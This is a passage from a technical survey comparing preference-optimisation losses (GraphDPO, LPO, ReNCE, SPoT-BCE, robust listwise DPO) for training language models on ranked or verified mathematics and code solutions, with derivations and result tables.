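GraphDPO's loss is the top-choice loss when there is one correct answer. When all the answers are strictly ordered, its terms multiply to the Plackett-Luce probability of that order. When there are two correct answers, the loss does not correspond to a ranking probability.

At equal scores, A comes first among A, C and D with probability 1/3, and so does B among B, C and D. The product of these probabilities is 1/9, and GraphDPO's loss before averaging is the negative logarithm of that product. But the probability that A and B take the top two places is 1/6, because six pairs are equally likely to take them. If each pair had probability 1/9, the six probabilities would add up to 2/3 instead of 1.

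Like the pairwise loss, the product treats dependent events as independent. Here the dependence comes from the wrong answers. If A ranks above both wrong answers, they are probably low in the ranking, so B is more likely to rank above them too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is a ranking likelihood for groups of tied answers only if one assumes independence. Yamashita and colleagues make the same point about partial orders in general.

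GraphDPO's loss is still a reasonable approximation. Both factors in the integral above fall as $u$ rises, so the average of their product is never smaller than the product of their averages. Those averages are GraphDPO's two probabilities. Its loss before averaging is therefore also an upper bound on the all-orders loss, and unlike Mult-DPO's bound, it never lowers a correct answer's score. At scores of 5, 5, 0 and 0, the product of GraphDPO's probabilities is 0.97, close to the exact probability of 0.98.

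An exact ranking likelihood does not guarantee better results either. The version of POLPO with a single full-success check uses the all-orders loss, and it did no better than GRPO on MBPP.

### A target share for each answer

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization* (LPO), treat equal rewards in another way. They turn the scores into shares of the list that add up to 1, calculate a target share for each answer, and train the model towards those targets:

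$$\text{target}_k = \frac{e^{R_k/\tau + s_k}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\tau + s_j}}$$

$R_k$ is the answer's reward, and $s_k$ is its score before the update. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the target favours high rewards. LPO's score has no factor $\beta$ and compares the model with the version that generated the samples. If answers A and B have equal rewards, their targets are in the ratio $e^{s_A - s_B}$, which is the ratio of their shares before the update. When the samples come from the current model, every score is zero, so A and B get equal targets.

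With $\tau$ set to the standard deviation of the rewards, as in GRPO, the targets in case two are 0.44 each for A and B and 0.06 each for C and D. All four shares start at 0.25. One version of LPO minimises the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the push on each answer equals its target minus its current share. The first push is +0.19 on each correct answer and −0.19 on each wrong one. If A's score then rises to 1 while the others stay at 0, A's share passes its target, and LPO pushes A down by 0.03 and B up by 0.27. The loss therefore affects tied answers too, because within each update it pushes equally rewarded answers toward the ratio they had at the start.

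Qu and colleagues measured variety more directly than the other papers in this section. They compared LPO with GRPO and two related methods on logic, mathematics, programming and geometry problems, each time giving LPO the same $\tau$ as the method it was compared with. The forward version of LPO had higher single-attempt accuracy in 13 of 15 comparisons, and in all 15 it solved more problems at least once when given several attempts. LPO's responses also generally had higher entropy, meaning the model spread its probability over more possible continuations.

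These results suggest that LPO preserves some variety, but they do not show that its treatment of ties is the reason. GRPO also gives A and B equal advantages, but unlike LPO, it doesn't correct the imbalance when one becomes more likely than the other. It also keeps pushing wrong answers down after LPO would have stopped. Either difference could affect variety. Entropy is an indirect measure of how many correct methods a model uses, because it also counts changes of wording and variation among wrong answers.

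### GraphDPO against losses that order ties

Liu and colleagues compared GraphDPO with other methods that trained on eight samples per problem. The table shows accuracy without the verified anchor, with standard deviations over several training runs. SWEPO is related to MPO and gives responses different weights.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 85.59 ± 0.30 | 84.00 ± 0.28 |
| DPO, best against worst | 87.05 ± 0.78 | 82.70 ± 0.42 |
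| PRO | 88.82 ± 0.16 | 82.30 ± 1.84 |
| LiPO | 89.65 ± 0.59 | 85.40 ± 0.28 |
| MPO | 89.98 ± 0.35 | 84.50 ± 0.42 |
| SWEPO | 91.29 ± 0.11 | 85.00 ± 0.85 |
| GraphDPO | 92.42 ± 0.33 | 87.40 ± 0.20 |

GraphDPO beat PRO by 3.60 points on GSM8K and 5.10 on MATH-500, far more than the variation between runs. It beat the best of the other methods by 1.13 points on GSM8K and 2.00 on MATH-500. The larger leads that Liu and colleagues report, 1.46 and 3.47, are for the anchored version.

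Liu and colleagues say that GraphDPO's improvement over PRO and LiPO isolates the effect of leaving ties unordered. The claim has some support for PRO. The original PRO has no reference model, but they describe their version as GraphDPO without the graph's edges and the anchor, which suggests that the two methods used the same score. PRO ranks all eight answers, including ties, even when every answer is correct.

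However, the two methods also combine the valid comparisons differently. PRO compares a correct answer with the correct answers ranked below it as well as with the wrong ones. Unlike GraphDPO, it does not average over the correct answers. Removing the ties changes both which answers a correct answer is compared with and the weight of each problem.

A smaller experiment with two samples per problem comes closer to isolating the effect of ties. If one answer is correct and the other is wrong, PRO and GraphDPO both reduce to DPO. If the answers tie, PRO still ranks one above the other, while GraphDPO skips the problem. Any difference in results should therefore come from the tied pairs. GraphDPO scored 88.78% on GSM8K and PRO scored 86.7%, a gap of about 27 test questions.

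Most of those ties were probably between correct answers. Given the untrained model's accuracy of 81%, pairs of correct answers would make up roughly 85% to 95% of the ties, depending on how much the problems vary in difficulty. The result suggests that ranking one correct answer above another does harm. But it comes from one training run per method, and the variation between runs with two samples is unknown.

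LiPO's results suggest that ties are only part of the explanation. If the LiPO baseline used LiPO-λ's weights with the verifier's results as labels, it gave each tied pair a weight of zero. It would then have left out the same ties as GraphDPO, contrary to Liu and colleagues' description, yet it scored 2.77 points lower than GraphDPO on GSM8K and 2.00 points lower on MATH-500. GRPO also gives equally correct answers equal weight, but it was less accurate than PRO on GSM8K.

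Liu and colleagues attribute GraphDPO's lead over MPO and SWEPO to comparing each correct answer with all the wrong ones. If MPO does use the summed-weight loss, its result is the closest thing here to a test of that loss against separate contrasts. GraphDPO, which uses separate contrasts, scored 2.4 points higher on GSM8K and 2.9 higher on MATH-500. At the $\beta$ used for MATH, the two losses would differ mainly in how they weight problems, so this lead would be weak evidence about variety.

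A cleaner test would add a randomly ordered comparison to GraphDPO, between correct answers in one run and between wrong answers in another, with everything else the same. This would also show which kind of tie matters more.

### ReNCE against DAPO and DPO

Zhang and Stratos trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with eight samples per problem. They compared ReNCE with GRPO, DAPO, and semi-online DPO, which draws new samples at intervals during training. DAPO is an extension of GRPO that drops problems whose samples all receive the same reward, loosens one of GRPO's limits on updates, and penalises overlong answers. The table shows average accuracy over all six benchmarks, over the two AIME competitions, and over the other four.

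| Method | All six | AIME 2024 and 2025 | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.3 | 46.3 | 67.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.8 | 34.6 | 69.4 |
| DAPO | 61.8 | 42.5 | 71.4 |
| ReNCE | 63.0 | 48.3 | 70.3 |

ReNCE's lead over DAPO comes entirely from AIME, and DAPO had a higher average on the other four benchmarks. The AIME figures are multiples of 1/120, which fits four attempts at each of 30 problems. Out of 240 attempts, ReNCE got 14 more right than DAPO.

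Zhang and Stratos report spreads of 9.6 points for ReNCE's overall average, 8.2 for DAPO's and 6.6 for semi-online DPO's. Each spread comes from four evaluations of one trained model, so it omits variation between training runs. Each is also the mean of the six benchmarks' spreads, which overstates the spread of the overall average because errors on different benchmarks partly cancel. If the benchmarks vary independently, the standard error of ReNCE's average is about two points. Its 1.2-point lead over DAPO could easily be chance, while its 5.2-point lead over semi-online DPO is about twice the standard error of the difference.

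Neither comparison tests how to handle ties among correct answers, because none of these methods ranks one correct answer above another. Semi-online DPO averages the DPO loss over every pair of a correct and a wrong answer. ReNCE combines those comparisons differently, but Zhang and Stratos also trained the two methods on different problems. ReNCE used only problems on which at most half the answers had the highest reward, and it permanently dropped those on which more than 80% did. Semi-online DPO removed only problems whose answers all had the same reward. The stricter filter significantly improved ReNCE in a separate test, so it may explain much of ReNCE's lead.

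ReNCE's rule for ties is flawed because it treats the answers with the highest reward in a group as correct, even when every answer in the group is wrong. If no answer is correct but some follow the required format, the loss trains the model towards those wrong answers. If all eight answers are wrong but follow the format, they tie for the highest reward, and the published algorithm permanently removes the problem as mastered.

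## When the verified solution is unlikely, ill-matched or wrong

All the losses so far train a model to score the anchor above the wrong answers. A model can do this while the anchor becomes less probable, or by learning the style of the reference solutions instead of the mathematics. The anchor can also be wrong, because verifiers sometimes accept wrong solutions.

### How the anchor can become less likely

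Suppose all four answers in case one start with a score of 0, which gives a top-choice loss of log 4, or 1.39. After some training, A scores −1 and each wrong answer scores −4. The model now picks A first with probability 0.87, and the loss falls to 0.14. But with $\beta = 0.1$, a score of −1 means A is about 22,000 times less probable than under the reference model. Scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0 would give the same loss.

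The lost probability goes to responses outside the list, which the loss doesn't include. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this pattern in Pythia-410M, a small language model. During DPO training on human preferences, the preferred and rejected responses both became less probable, while probability became concentrated on outputs that were already likely. *ACPO* (2026) reports a related pattern in a model that takes images and text, where the preferred response's score rose briefly under DPO and then declined.

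A can become less probable even though its own coefficient is positive, because a push on one answer moves the others too. Take a single pair with coefficients $+a$ for A and $-a$ for B. A small training step changes their log-probabilities in proportion to

$$\Delta_A = a\,(g_A \cdot g_A - g_A \cdot g_B), \qquad \Delta_B = a\,(g_A \cdot g_B - g_B \cdot g_B)$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, as before. If $g_A$ has length 1, $g_B$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, then $g_A \cdot g_B$ is 1.2. A changes by $-0.2a$ and B by $-2.8a$, so the gap widens while both answers become less probable.

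*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that several earlier papers attribute the effect to pairs whose preferred and rejected responses are similar, although those papers measured similarity in different ways. It also links the effect to DPO's tendency to reduce accuracy in mathematics. Few responses to a mathematics problem are correct, so when a correct response loses probability, a wrong one can easily gain it.

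Lin and Han trained on 4,000 pairs of very similar solutions. Each pair had a failed solution from Qwen3-8B and a version in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, corrected the errors and changed as little else as possible. Later in DPO training, the corrected solutions' scores no longer grew steadily, while the failed solutions' scores fell sharply. This is milder than what Pang and colleagues saw, because Lin and Han do not report that the corrected solutions became less probable than at the start. Still, DPO did not improve the model's mathematics.

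They replaced DPO with a loss, SPoT-BCE, that uses each score separately:

$$L_{\text{BCE}} = -\log \sigma(s_A) - \log \sigma(-s_B)$$

If A scores −1 and B scores −4, DPO pushes A up by 0.05 because A already leads B by 3, while SPoT-BCE pushes A up by 0.73 because A's own score is low. The table compares the losses on the same 4,000 problems. The mathematics figures are averages over six benchmarks, and IFEval tests whether the model still follows instructions.

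| Training | Mathematics | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 83.0 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 84.7 |
| Likelihood of the corrected solution only | 50.5 | 80.0 |
| SPoT-BCE | 51.5 | 85.8 |
| SPoT-BCO | 52.1 | 84.8 |

SPoT-BCO subtracts a running average of all the scores before applying the same loss. A general fall in scores would lower that average too, so this version has less built-in protection against such a fall, although in practice it gave the corrected solutions higher scores than SPoT-BCE did. Because SPoT-BCE doesn't subtract a shared average, it is the cleaner test of using each score separately. It led DPO by 4.6 points, but nearly two thirds of that lead came from the two AIME competitions, which together have only 60 problems.

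The same idea extends to lists. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, developed a family of ranking losses in which each score enters separately. If one of these losses puts all its weight on the first rank, it becomes

$$L = e^{-s_A} + \sum_{j \neq A} q_j\, s_j$$

where the weights $q_j$ add up to 1. A's coefficient is $e^{-s_A}$, which grows from 1 to 2.7 as its score falls from 0 to −1. Haldar and colleagues spread the weight over all ranks, however. With four equal scores, their weights give coefficients of +0.50, +0.25, −0.11 and −0.64, so this version pushes up the second answer even if it is wrong. It beat the full-ranking loss with all four models they tested on chat responses, but a reward model supplied the rankings and no response was a verified solution.

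### Adding a likelihood term

The usual remedy is a likelihood term like the one that Pang and colleagues added to DPO:

$$L = L_{\text{top}} - \frac{\alpha}{T} \log p(A)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in A, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. Since $\log p(A) = s_A/\beta + \log q(A)$, the term adds $\alpha/(\beta T)$ to A's coefficient. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a solution of 200 tokens, it adds 0.05. This is small compared with the 0.5 that A gets from one comparison at equal scores, but it doesn't shrink as A's score rises above the others.

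In the example with gradients of lengths 1 and 2, A's log-probability now changes by $-0.2a + 0.05$. At first $a$ is 0.5, so A still becomes less probable. It starts to recover once $a$ drops below 0.25, when the score gap passes ln 3, or about 1.1. A stronger term would prevent the initial fall.

The term greatly improved accuracy in Pang and colleagues' early test on GSM8K, but it has costs.

First, the term can also make wrong answers more probable. In the same example, it adds 0.06 to the change in B's log-probability, and B's probability starts to rise once the gap passes about 3.8. When Lin and Han trained only on corrected solutions, the wrong solutions also became more probable, because each pair shares most of its text. A ranking loss counteracts this effect, but less so as the gap grows.

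The model can also lose other abilities. Likelihood training pushes just as hard on a solution the model has already learned, so it keeps moving the model away from its starting point. In the table above, training only on the likelihood of corrected solutions improved mathematics but lowered IFEval by three points. When Lin and Han combined preference training with a likelihood term, IFEval fell from 83.0 to 81.5, while the average on AIME and AMC, another mathematics competition, rose by only 0.7 points. They seem to have used about 2,000 pairs in that test. They did not report plain DPO on the same pairs, so the effect of the likelihood term alone is unclear.

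A third drawback is that the term favours one solution over other correct ones, a problem Wang and colleagues also identified when they inserted reference solutions into GRPO.

Other remedies can also fail. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) tested Cal-DPO, which is meant to stop preferred responses from losing probability, on general chat data. Cal-DPO scored 4.56 and 7.45 on two measures of response quality, compared with 9.37 and 16.77 for plain DPO.

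### A reference solution in a different style

A reference solution may be shorter than the model's samples, use different notation or order its steps differently. These differences recur across the dataset, so the model can lower the loss on many problems at once by learning the reference solutions' style.

Suppose that A is a 100-token reference solution and that training makes each of its tokens 50% more probable, only because the model has picked up the dataset's wording. With $\beta = 0.1$, A's score rises to about 4.1. If the wrong answers' scores stay at 0, A's coefficient, $1 - p_A$, falls from 0.75 to 0.05, which makes the push 15 times weaker even though the model may be no better at the problem. With $\beta = 0.002$, the coefficient would still be 0.73, so training would keep teaching the mathematics, but also the style.

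None of the wrong answers on this list is in the dataset's style, so the loss never compares a right and a wrong solution written that way. Drawing new samples during training partly fixes this, because as the model adopts the style, its new mistakes appear in that style too, and their scores rise along with A's. The anchor's coefficient then recovers, and the comparison depends more on the mathematics. This correction doesn't happen with a fixed set of samples collected before training.

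The score sums over tokens, so differences in length can cause problems even when the responses have the same style. If every token in all the responses becomes 1% less probable, the score of a 1,000-token sample falls by 1.0 at $\beta = 0.1$, while that of a 100-token anchor falls by only 0.1. The anchor gains 0.9 relative to the sample, even though it has become less probable and the model has learned nothing about the problem.

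Liu and colleagues say in their limitations section that putting the mathematics anchors inside the model's reasoning markers brings the solutions close to what the model would write. They say this may make anchoring look more useful than it would be with an unfamiliar solution. The markers remove an obvious difference in format, but the wording inside them still comes from the dataset. On APPS, using human-written programs as anchors still gave a small gain, so anchoring may not depend on the markers.

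Lin and Han offer more direct evidence that the source of a correct solution matters. They trained Qwen3-8B on Gemini's solutions, on Qwen3-8B's own correct solutions, and on Qwen3-8B's failed solutions after Gemini corrected them. The table shows average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks, which was 46.8% before training.

| Correct solutions | Likelihood training | SPoT-BCO, 2,000 pairs |
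|---|---|---|
| Written by Gemini | 41.0 | 44.1 |
| Written by the model | 47.3 | – |
| Written by the model, corrected by Gemini | 50.5 | 49.0 |

Gemini's own solutions made the model worse under both kinds of training, although all of them reached the right answer. Correcting the model's own attempts gave much better results with the same number of examples. Style may not explain the whole difference, because a corrected solution also shows where the attempt went wrong. Lin and Han also found that discarding heavily rewritten solutions raised the average from 50.2% to 52.1%, with 4,000 pairs in both cases.

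Corrected solutions have two drawbacks as anchors. Each needs an editor that can solve the problem, and Lin and Han spent about $278 on Gemini for their 4,000 pairs. They also closely resemble the wrong answers ranked below them, and earlier papers attribute falling likelihood to such similar pairs. That may be why DPO barely improved accuracy on these pairs, while SPoT-BCE improved it by almost five points.

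A verified solution drawn from the model's own samples already matches the others in style, but the model often fails to produce one for the hardest problems. Such solutions exist only for problems the model can already sometimes solve, which may be why training Qwen3-8B on its own correct solutions raised its average by only half a point.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier that compares only final answers passes flawed solutions that end in the right number. In the question about clips, a response might mistakenly take 48 as the sales for May and 24 as those for April, and still get 72. If it is the only response that passes, it becomes the anchor, and both the ranking loss and a likelihood term train the model to favor it. Using a reference solution from the dataset as the anchor avoids this problem at the top of the list, provided that solution is correct.

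The verifier can also make the opposite error and fail a correct answer. Suppose it wrongly fails B, and that A and B have both risen to a score of 2 while C and D remain at 0. The top-choice loss then gives B a coefficient of −0.44, while C and D, the real mistakes, get −0.06 each.

Liu and colleagues present this weighting as protection against noise, because responses with low scores get exponentially smaller pushes. This limits the harm when the verifier wrongly fails a response with a low score. But when the verifier fails a correct answer, training on similar solutions may well have made that answer more probable, and then the weighting makes the error more harmful.

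Random errors also change where training stops. Take two answers, A and B, and suppose that A is correct but the verifier swaps the labels 10% of the time. With $d = s_A - s_B$, the average loss is

$$-0.9 \log \sigma(d) - 0.1 \log \sigma(-d)$$

and the average push that widens the gap is

$$0.9\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(d)\bigr) - 0.1\,\sigma(d) = 0.9 - \sigma(d)$$

This reaches zero when $\sigma(d) = 0.9$, or $d = \ln 9$, about 2.2. With an error rate of 1%, the gap would stop growing at $\ln 99$, about 4.6. With perfect labels, the push never reaches zero and the gap can grow without limit.

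With $\beta = 0.1$, a limit of 2.2 still allows the ratio of A's probability to B's to grow to about 3.5 billion times its value under the reference model. Random errors at this rate therefore need not prevent the model from learning to prefer correct answers, although they add noise to each training step.

The calculation assumes that the model can't predict the verifier's errors. If the verifier rejects every answer written as a fraction, the model can predict the errors from the answer's format. Training then teaches the model to avoid fractions, and correct labels on other responses don't undo this. A 1% error rate concentrated on one format could therefore do more lasting harm to the model's use of that format than a 10% rate spread at random.

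### Training against the worst ranking

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, start from the full-ranking loss and allow for errors in the ranking. Their loss mixes the observed order, $\sigma_{\text{obs}}$, with whichever order currently gives the largest loss:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{full}}(\sigma_{\text{obs}}) + \rho\,\max_{\sigma} L_{\text{full}}(\sigma)$$

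The constant $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the worst order gets. Finding that order doesn't require checking all 24 orders of four answers, because it always runs from the lowest score to the highest. To see why, write the full-ranking loss as

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_i s_i + \sum_i \log \sum_{j \ge i} e^{s_j}$$

The first sum is the same for every order. The second adds, at each pick, the logarithm of the total over the answers that remain. Picking the lowest-scoring answers first keeps those totals as large as possible, which maximises the loss.

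With two answers and perfect labels, $\rho = 0.1$ stops the gap at ln 9, the same value that 10% flipped labels produce under ordinary training. If 10% of the labels are randomly flipped, the push becomes $0.81 - \sigma(d)$, and the gap stops at about 1.45. In this simple case, the robust loss only shrinks the gap further and does not correct the errors. Any benefit must come from fitting individual wrong labels less closely when many prompts share the model's parameters.

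Wu and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general prompts with four graded responses each. They corrupted some of the training rankings, either by swapping the two neighbouring responses with the closest grades (near-tie noise) or by moving a lower-ranked response to first place (top-rank noise). They then used Kendall's tau to measure how well each model ranked new responses. Tau is 1 when the model's ranking matches the correct order, 0 when the two are unrelated and −1 when the ranking is reversed.

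| Model | Corrupted rankings | Full ranking | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Near-tie, 40% | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Near-tie, 100% | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Top-rank, 40% | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Top-rank, 100% | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
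| Qwen3-8B | Near-tie, 40% | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3-8B | Near-tie, 100% | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Qwen3-8B | Top-rank, 40% | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-8B | Top-rank, 100% | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

With $\rho = 0.05$, the robust loss beat the full-ranking loss in all eight tests with noise and lost in both tests without it. With $\rho = 0.10$, it lost in nine of the ten. The method therefore needs careful tuning, which is harder when the only available labels are noisy. Most of the gains are small and come without error bars. An increase of 0.04 in Kendall's tau, about the largest here, means the model orders roughly two more pairs in every 100 correctly.

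Ranking the wrong response first did far more damage than misordering near-tied responses. When every ranking had the wrong winner, plain DPO fell to 0.036 with the smaller model and 0.039 with the larger one. The full-ranking loss did better, probably because the order of the remaining responses was still informative. The top-choice loss doesn't use that order, since all its comparisons involve the anchor.

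Wu and colleagues also let the model write its own responses during training, and a reward model ranked four per prompt. When they trained Qwen3-8B this way, GPT-4 judged its response better than the dataset's preferred response 28.9% of the time with $\rho = 0.05$ and 23.8% with the ordinary loss. This setup is closer to training on sampled solutions, but the reward model's errors are about how good a response is rather than, as with a verifier, whether an answer is correct.

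The method does not directly apply to verified anchors. Once A has the highest score, the worst ranking puts it last, so part of the loss pushes down the solution most likely to be correct. If A is a trusted reference solution, one could allow only rankings that keep it first. Only the order of the other answers would then be uncertain, and when those are all wrong, the top-choice loss already leaves them unordered.

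A sampled anchor is less certain, so it makes more sense to allow for the possibility that another response should rank first. But planning for the worst case would mean treating the lowest-scoring response as the correct one. When a verifier rejects a correct answer because of its format, that answer may be one of the highest-scoring responses. Using a second verifier to recheck high-scoring responses that failed would address that error more directly.
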